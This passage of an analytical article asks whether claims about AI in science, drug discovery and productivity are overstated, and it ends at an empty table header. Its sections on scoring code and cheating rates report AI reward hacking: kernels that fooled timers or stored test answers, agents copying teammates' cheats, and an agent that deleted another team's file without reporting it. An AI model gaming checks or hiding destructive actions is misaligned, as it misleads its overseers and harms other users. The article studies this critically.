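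AI judges scored almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or probability. The judges also favoured the AI hypotheses. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses 7.30 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so the study cannot establish which group was more novel. The scientists were also biased towards ideas that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses regardless of how highly they rated them.

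The models also rarely predicted that an expected effect would be absent. People do this in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did it less often. In 90.6% of the cases where researchers had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this from a literature that favours positive findings. Chauhan (2026) makes a similar argument in *Dead Science Walking* and estimates that an AI pipeline could amplify the literature's bias 2.18 times. That estimate is the product of assumed multipliers for finding papers (1.4), summarising them (1.3) and judging ideas (1.2), none of which has been measured in a working system.

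One possible remedy is to have AI agents criticise a claim and try to refute it before accepting it. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested such pipelines with five models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. It measured the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are false (1 − PPV). Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became so cautious that they often answered "uncertain". In many conditions there were no accepted claims, so the rate was undefined. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and accepted nearly everything, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. That figure depends heavily on the mix of claims, because a system that accepts every claim has a rate equal to the share of false claims in the test. More worryingly, the rate rose for every model tested when models repeatedly refined their own work.

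*Position* (Eulig, 2026) examined whether agents notice when their own data contradict them, using a physics task rather than a biomedical one. Agents ran a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and looked for a way to tell muons from electrons by when their light arrived. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent's result held up on the data it presented, but its explanation of that result was contradicted by its data or went beyond the conditions it had tested. The same thing happened in 3 of 8 runs with two other models.

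Three of the four Opus cases came from the five runs with an open-ended question. Those agents measured the share of light that arrived early in each event, defining "early" relative to the event's total length. At 10 metres the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents attributed the difference to a sharper initial burst from electrons. But counting the light in a fixed window of one nanosecond reverses the order, with 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. At 25 metres the agents' measure was 0.51 for both. None of the three tried the fixed window, although they already had the data.

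That weakens the link between inflated claims and verification difficulty, because these agents overstated claims that they could have checked themselves. Clearer instructions may help, since none of the five agents that had to follow a set procedure that included challenging their own conclusions made this error. But the samples are small, and the procedure also required them to test all three distances. The models named in these three studies are also older than the best models of late 2026, which may judge claims better.

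### What laboratories have confirmed

Developers can reply that experiments have supported several of these hypotheses, and that human researchers also start with many ideas that fail. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) agrees that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI scientist systems, but describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

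The evidence for Robin has become stronger since 2025. In a May 2026 update to their announcement, Rodriques and colleagues report validation in primary human RPE stem cells, which come from human tissue rather than a long-established cell line. They also describe a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and nobody had previously proposed for macular degeneration. The same team did this work, so it does not show whether an independent laboratory would find the same effects. Such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, 2026).

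Most of the confirmation of Kosmos's findings has come from further data analysis. Its most ambitious finding is that, with age, certain neurons lose the proteins that keep an "eat-me" signal off their surface, which would expose them to the brain's immune cells. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's mouse data, though the changes were smaller, and a comparable trend in people with Alzheimer's disease. These comparisons support the change in gene activity, but showing that immune cells remove the neurons would take an experiment.

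Confirmed examples are also hard to interpret without a count of the failures. Even for Robin, the number of drugs tested is unclear. The first round had five candidates according to the preprint, but ten according to FutureHouse's announcement. Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry in which developers would record every AI-generated hypothesis before anyone tests it, so that outsiders could see how many had failed.

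## An AI-designed drug in clinical trials

Companies normally enter a clinical trial in a public registry before they treat anyone, whereas nobody has to report a failed cell experiment. A large randomised trial also gives very strong evidence of whether a drug works. Rentosertib, from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine, is one of the few AI-designed drugs to have reached such a trial. Headlines about it tend to combine three claims: that the drug works, that AI found it, and that AI makes drug development faster or more likely to succeed. The trial can settle only whether the drug works, and not before September 2027.

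Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts median survival at about two to four years after diagnosis. Approved drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it.

### Choosing the target and the molecule

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico chose its target. The company's PandaOmics software combined molecular data from patients' lung tissue, networks of gene interactions, and text from papers, grant applications and trials. Insilico limited the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and kept only novel ones that a small molecule could block. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

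Insilico had tested the software by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies later took up. This test is easy to score, but it measures how well the software predicted the industry's interest, not whether the targets led to working drugs.

TNIK was new as a target for IPF, but much of the reasoning for targeting it was already in the literature, as with Robin's drug-repurposing ideas. Earlier studies had linked TNIK to several pathways that drive scarring, and an older TNIK inhibitor, KY-05009, had blocked a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells.

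A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK that Insilico's staff had selected from published crystal structures. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules bound tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team improved them. The final molecule had a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 4.3 nM.

At this stage, outsiders could check the chemistry and repeat the animal tests. In mice with chemically scarred lungs, the two higher doses reduced the scarred area by more than 75%. *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* later reported that the TNIK inhibitor KY-05009 reduced scarring in the lungs of irradiated mice, which supports the choice of target. But at higher concentrations rentosertib also blocks other kinases involved in scarring, so even if it helps patients,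 blocking TNIK may not be the whole reason.

Ren and colleagues report that it took roughly 18 months to get from target discovery to the chosen molecule. The first human tests, which included a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, brought the total to about 30 months. Because the participants didn't have the disease, those tests could show how they tolerated the drug and how long it stayed in their blood, but not whether it was an effective treatment.

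### The phase 2a trial

The first trial in patients took place at 22 sites in China, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), the investigators randomly assigned 71 people to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received what.

| Treatment | Patients | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
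|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The trial was designed mainly to measure safety, its primary outcome. Insilico reported that the trial met this goal because overall rates of adverse events were similar across groups. But serious events were most common at 60 mg once a day. With groups this small, chance could easily explain a difference of 7 against 3, but the trial couldn't rule out a real increase. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

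The encouraging result came from a secondary outcome, forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. In the group taking 60 mg once a day, average FVC rose by 98.4 mL, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 mL, with an interval from a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL.

The drug's apparent benefit is the difference between the groups, 118.7 mL. The two intervals imply standard errors of about 45 and 49 mL, so the standard error of the difference is √(45² + 49²), or about 66 mL. That gives a 95% interval from −11 to +248 mL, which is consistent with a large benefit or none. The trial also tested three schedules, and if none of them worked, at least one would beat the placebo this convincingly about 9% of the time.

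Insilico describes the effect on the lungs as dose-dependent. But when the company released the first results in 2024, GEN reported no meaningful improvement in the other two groups, one of which took the same daily total of 60 mg in two equal doses. The difference might be due to chance, or to the higher peak that a single large dose reaches in the blood.

In their paper, the investigators called the quality-of-life results "largely inconclusive" and asked for larger and longer trials. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, went further in GEN, saying the improvement suggested the drug could "stop or even reverse" the disease, which no approved treatment does. Insilico Medicine called the paper "the industry's first proof-of-concept clinical validation of AI-driven drug discovery". Twelve weeks of data from 18 people on the best dosing schedule cannot support either statement.

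### Why the next trial takes a year

Early gains in lung disease can disappear. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports a trial in which the higher dose of another drug slowed the loss of FVC until week 10, so the drug would have looked helpful if the trial had ended then. By week 26, however, patients on that dose had lost an estimated 158 mL, compared with 64 mL in the control group.

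The trial of nerandomilast, an IPF drug that US regulators approved in October 2025, was much closer to a decisive check. It included 1,177 patients, and *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports results for the 196 in the United States. After 52 weeks, those on the higher dose had lost 126 mL and those on placebo had lost 258 mL. The 132 mL difference is close to rentosertib's, but its 95% interval (34 to 230 mL) excludes zero.

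Rentosertib is now in a similar trial. It will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). The primary outcome is the yearly rate of FVC decline. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9, 2026, that the first patient had received a dose.

Other recent phase 3 trials in IPF have enrolled about 600 to 1,250 people, according to *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Still, 320 participants may be enough. If half receive the drug, and FVC varies as much as it did among nerandomilast's American patients, the trial should measure the difference between the groups to within about 60 mL. It would almost certainly detect a benefit of 119 mL, but would have only an even chance of detecting a benefit half that size.

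A trial held only in China also does not meet the phase 2a investigators' recommendation to test the drug on patients from around the world. Insilico had planned a 60-person trial in the United States, with the main data due in February 2026. In June 2026, *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* still described that trial as one that "will be conducted".

### Whether AI found the drug

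A successful trial would not show how much of the discovery was the AI's work. The evidence for that is Insilico's own account, in which software ranked the targets and generated molecules, while people set the filters, chose the binding pocket and tested the results. Few AI drug programmes have published as much detail, but the account does not show whether experienced biologists would have picked TNIK without the software.

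No regulator defines "AI-discovered". IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that works in this field, largely relies on companies' own descriptions. Loose definitions make it easy to claim a "first". Xu's hospital, PUMCH, said in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* that the phase 2a trial had tested "the world's first AI-discovered drug". But DSP-1181, which the British company Exscientia helped design with AI, had already entered human trials in January 2020.

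Insilico likewise announced the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug, although Generate:Biomedicines had begun a phase 3 trial of an AI-engineered asthma antibody nine months earlier. Insilico has a better case for a narrower claim, that rentosertib is the first drug to reach phase 3 with both its target and its molecule chosen by AI. Anyone can compare the trials' dates in minutes, so difficulty of checking does not explain the overstated "firsts".

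### Whether AI saves time

Insilico says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for preclinical development, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods. Its average may be accurate, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference. The average covers projects that produced a molecule, and these may have had easier targets, more money or a later starting point than the projects behind the industry figure.

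The choice of starting point alone can change how fast AI drug development appears to be. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 analysis in which AI drug companies took a median of 6.5 years from their founding to their first phase 1 trial. That figure includes the time spent building the company and its software, so it is no fairer a measure of how long a single project takes.

To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare AI projects with conventional ones that had similar targets, diseases, budgets and starting dates, including abandoned ones. Better still, a large drug company could randomly assign projects to teams with and without the software. Even taken at face value, Insilico's figures imply a saving of one to three years in a process that usually takes 10 to 15.

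### Whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often

The most widely cited success rates come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the analysis's percentages. The historical rates below come from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, and the intervals are calculated from the counts.

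| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | About 40% |

There were no phase 3 results to count. The phase 1 success rate looks better than usual. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* plausibly suggests that AI may be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, which is mostly what phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and the AI drugs did no better than others in that phase.

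The groups may also have differed from the start. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The 2024 analysis also counted repurposed drugs, which people have often already taken safely. Most of the 75 compounds it found had not finished their trials, so the results came from the programmes that had finished first.

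Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that a drug's chance of getting through all three phases could rise from 5–10% to about 9–18%. Dimensions quotes them as taking the observed rates "at face value" and assuming the historical success rate for phase 3. Almost all of the projected gain therefore comes from the results of 24 drugs in phase 1.

Better numbers will take a long time to collect. To reliably detect a rise in phase 2 success from 40% to 50%, researchers would need results from nearly 400 drugs in each group. IntuitionLabs reports a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. A drug can complete a trial and still fail it, so these counts don't measure success.

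### Failures and late-stage results

Several AI-linked drugs have failed after a promising start. BenevolentAI tested its eczema treatment BEN-2293 in a phase 2a trial of 91 adults. Like rentosertib, the drug met its safety goal, but the company reported in 2023 that it had not relieved itch or inflammation. In a trial of Recursion's REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, lesions shrank in 50% of high-dose patients and 28% of those on placebo. Recursion still dropped the drug in May 2025, and *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision partly to limited efficacy.

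Other programmes ended earlier. Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based software, stopped work on the cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in phase 1. Exscientia designed DSP-1181 in under 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years, but its partner abandoned the drug after phase 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that the drug's safety results were favourable, so whether it counts as a phase 1 success depends on how success is defined.

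The strongest late-stage result is for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that only some people would call AI-designed. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger's software, and Takeda now owns it. In June 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported that zasocitinib had beaten Sotyktu, a rival pill that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2. Its phase 3 trials covered nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026), and a US decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Because TYK2 was already a proven target, zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but it is little evidence on whether AI can find new ones.

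### The cost of waiting

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial could show clearly whether the drug works, but the drug came from an old generation of AI. Insilico had the molecule by 2021, when it began the first human study. Even if all 320 patients had started treatment on the day Insilico announced the first dose, none would complete the 52 weeks before September 2027, and recruitment will push the result later. Counting from 2021, it will have taken at least six years to find out whether the design worked. The trial won't show what the models of late 2026 can do for drug discovery, because they had no part in choosing the target or designing the molecule.

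## Reports that AI speeds up or automates research

Every report that AI speeds up research, including Insilico's claim to have saved time, depends on how long the work would have taken without AI. That figure has to come from a comparison group or an estimate. Forecasters use these reports more directly than reports of single discoveries, because they need to know how much AI already helps researchers before they can predict what comes next.

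### The paper on a materials laboratory

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company gave an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams. According to The Decoder, the company employed more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool reportedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

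Forecasters had lacked evidence of this kind. The subjects were working scientists, and random assignment would rule out the possibility that the best teams had adopted the tool first. Futurism lists The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and The Atlantic among the outlets that covered the findings. Dellinger (2025) recalls in *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* that MIT promoted the research, which had "floored" professors in the field. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress also referred to the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. No journal had accepted the paper when it received this attention.

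The Wall Street Journal later reported that the doubts began in January 2025, when a computer scientist with experience in materials research approached Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had praised the work. He asked how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. The timing was also surprising, because the paper dated the tool's introduction to 2022, more than a year before Google DeepMind published GNoME. Even in 2024, critics of GNoME could find no demonstrated use for its new compounds.

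Acemoglu and Autor took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. On May 16, 2025, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper, but he had not done so, so MIT made the request itself. The Atlantic reports that arXiv removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements.

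Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion. They could not ask the company whether the experiment had taken place, because they did not know which company it was. They could not recompute the 44%, because the data were confidential. To repeat the study, they would have needed another large company willing to withhold a promising tool from half its teams and wait for the patents. They could only judge whether the story was plausible. The critics of the tumour microbiome paper, by contrast, had downloaded the original team's data and recounted the bacteria. Student privacy laws still prevent MIT from disclosing exactly what its review found.

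Even so, the paper was discredited after about six months, while *Nature* took almost 26 to correct the A-Lab paper. The difference is probably that MIT could question its own student, which ordinary readers could not do. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke publicly because the paper was already affecting projections about AI and science. Losing the paper as evidence puts forecasters back where they were before November 2024, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

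### METR's trials with software developers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a much smaller experiment but released the data. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 developers supplied 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from well-known open-source projects they regularly contributed to. For each task, the developers first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI tools such as Cursor Pro. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into several or writing longer code.

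For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes. After the experiment, they believed it had taken about 80, but the measured average was 119. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been small, but a saving as large as the developers perceived was very unlikely. METR (2026) later put the gap between belief and measurement at 40 percentage points.

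An earlier trial at Google had found the opposite effect. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers the same complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The two results are compatible because METR's developers were working on code they knew well, where an assistant has less to add, and the tools also differed. Both trials measured the effect on particular people doing particular work, so a forecaster who had seen only one could easily have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

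METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The estimates below are from METR (2026):

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

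The slowdown had apparently gone, but METR does not trust the size of the new estimates. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not tell how long each task had taken.

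The people and tasks missing from the trial are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks its results are likely to understate the benefit. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve, because participants must be willing to work without AI.

METR published the data from both studies, so outsiders can at least test how much the answer depends on the analysis, which they could not have done for the materials laboratory. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on context.

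### Speed-ups that came from the scoring code

It should be much simpler to check whether a program runs faster than to check whether a person works faster. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote *kernels*, the small programs that do calculations on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Its software ran and timed each kernel, compared the output with the correct answer, and based further attempts on the best ones.

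Within about a day, programmers on social media had tried the published kernels and found that some of the speedups were false. One kernel reported to be about 150 times faster than the standard version was three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory-related flaw in the scoring code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

*Kernel Contracts* (2026) summarises the results of a stricter test that Sakana's researchers later built. Some kernels had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, for instance by storing the answers to the test inputs instead of calculating them. Stricter checking reduced the overall speed-up across 200 standard tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, so the system had made real improvements, but about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared.

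Other teams had the same problem. A chip can run several queues of instructions, called streams, at once. The timer used in *CUDA-L1* (2025) waited only for the main stream. During training, the model produced kernels that moved their work to another stream, so the timer stopped before the calculation had finished. The team found this in 82 of 250 kernels, which gave an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times. They could close the loophole by making the timer wait for every stream.

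A year later, tests still had to guard against such tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, 14.5% of its AI agents' submissions. Most often, the agents had done the arithmetic at a lower precision than the task required and then converted the result back. In other cases, they had replaced the timing function.

Bugs in scoring code do more harm in an automated search than in ordinary testing. If one kernel in a thousand exploits a bug, it barely affects the average, but a system that keeps the highest-scoring kernels will keep that one and build on it. An implausibly high score is therefore a reason to inspect the scorer first.

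An easy check before the announcement would have caught Sakana's error, as it would have with OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems. Sakana did publish the kernels, which made a quick correction possible. If it had released only its table of speed-ups, sceptics would have had little evidence of an error beyond the suspiciously good numbers.

### Flaws that readers of a paper would miss

Some AI scientist systems do a whole machine-learning project, from the idea to the finished paper. Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four flaws in such work:

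- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** the system tests its method on datasets that suit it.
- **Data leakage:** the same problem that inflated scores in biomedical studies.
- **Metric misuse:** the system reports whichever measure of performance looks best, even if another one fits the research question better.
- **Post-hoc selection bias:** the system tries several methods and reports only the one that did best on the test data.

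The evaluation covered two prominent open-source systems, according to Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*. Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model could detect each flaw, first from the paper alone and then with the system's logs and code as well:

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
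| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Using the papers, the detector scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the logs and code, it averaged 74% but falsely flagged 22% to 42% of the sound cases, depending on the flaw.

The detector was a language model from 2025, and a human specialist or a newer model might notice more. But even a skilled reader cannot detect post-hoc selection if a system tries ten methods and the paper mentions only the one with the luckiest result. The logs would show all ten, and saving them takes few resources. Mo recommends that research software by default record everything an AI agent does, but notes that no major journal requires researchers to submit such records.

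How hard this kind of research is to verify depends largely on what the developer releases, because an experiment that is easy to audit with its logs is nearly impossible to audit without them.

### How often current models cheat

Kernels that fool a timer are an example of *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, based on 25 scenarios in which agents carry out ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results:

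| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

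Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. A forecaster should therefore treat a high automatic score from Gemini 3.8 Flash with much more suspicion than the same score from GPT-6.2 Astra, unless somebody has inspected how the model got the score.

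Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes the scores more trustworthy in one way, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests. The company pays for these public evaluations itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers. Measured cheating rates may also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, treats its own as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

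The rate of cheating also depends on how people set up the work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that shared their attempts with teammates. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that then saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Companies increasingly assign research to large teams of agents, so the rate for an agent working alone could poorly predict the rate for a team.

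### Where scientists gain time

Most scientists cannot test an idea in minutes, as software engineers can. In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a report that combined a survey of 637 scientists with data on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

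This is what Tomašev and colleagues predicted would happen when ideas become easy to produce but physical tests remain slow. It also shows why a speed-up in one stage can't be assumed to apply to the whole project. Suppose a project needs two months of reading and planning and ten months in the laboratory. If AI makes the first part four times faster, the project shrinks from 12 months to 10.5, a saving of about 13%. A scientist could accurately report planning experiments four times faster, but applying that figure to the whole project would greatly overstate the time saved.

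Checking AI output also takes up some of the time saved. Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist and a lead author of the report, told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The burden is heavier in fields where checking requires a laboratory. Robots may eventually help, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou said that today's automated laboratories can mostly do only some kinds of chemistry, and work with animals is much harder to automate.

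The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and Google sells the kind of tool it was asking about. These problems would not easily explain why so many respondents complained of a growing backlog. The answers about time saved deserve more caution, because the developers in METR's study were wrong about how much time AI saved them.

### Self-reports, automatic scores and controlled trials

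METR has studied AI's effect on technical work by all three methods, and the results differ widely:

| Type of evidence | What METR studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 349 technical workers, early 2026 | 3 times as fast, with work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much (medians) |
| Controlled trial | 57 developers, late 2025 | 1.22 times as fast for returning developers, 1.04 times for new ones |
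| Automatic score, with people randomly assigned to a model | Claude Fable 5 against the older Opus 4.6 on one task | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 |

The trial figures are time savings expressed as relative speeds, so 18% less time becomes 1/0.82, or 1.22. The groups, dates and tasks differ, which explains some of the gap. The last result compares two AI models, so it does not measure the benefit of using AI.

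Self-reports are easy to collect, even for work that nobody has found a way to score. METR's survey separated speed from value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may have been unusually keen on AI.

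Automatic scores avoid these errors of memory and judgement, and anyone with the test can reproduce the results. But they are vulnerable to reward hacking, and people can build such tests only for tasks with a clear measure of success. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

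Controlled trials are the only one of the three methods that directly measures what would have happened otherwise, but they are expensive, and people increasingly refuse to join the group without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's current attempt to get around this. Every participant gets the same task, making an AI training program run faster, and is randomly assigned a model to use. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Participants never have to work without AI and can't hold back a task, but the result covers only one task, with an easily measured outcome.

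A faster tool may not lead to more finished work. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order suddenly cut off access to Fable 5, and many developers had to go back to an older model until July 1. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), the rate at which projects accepted these developers' code barely changed. This is modest evidence that the 1.8-fold gain would shrink outside a fixed task, since the interruption lasted less than three weeks and a count of accepted changes doesn't reflect their size or quality.

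METR made the most ambitious attempt to combine several kinds of evidence, but it had the same problem as the materials paper. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

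Readers cannot easily judge which figure is best. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers are still far better placed than those who read Toner-Rodgers's paper in 2024, because the assessment names the company, an outside group has seen the data, and a table lists the important evidence that METR could not discuss. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have chosen the same interpretations as METR.

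## Whether verification difficulty predicted inflation in these cases

The table below compares 21 claims from the seven cases. Each claim has its own row, even when several come from the same announcement. The ratings are judgements, and another reader might rate some claims a grade higher or lower.

Verification difficulty is low if an outsider could finish the decisive check in about a day, medium if it takes weeks or months of specialist work, and high if it takes years or depends on closed records. An overstatement is mild if correcting it leaves the claim nearly intact, moderate if a weaker version still has support, and severe if the main point loses its support. "Open" means nobody had settled the matter by December 2026.

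| Claim | Decisive check | Difficulty, cost and delay | Inflated assertion | Severity | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
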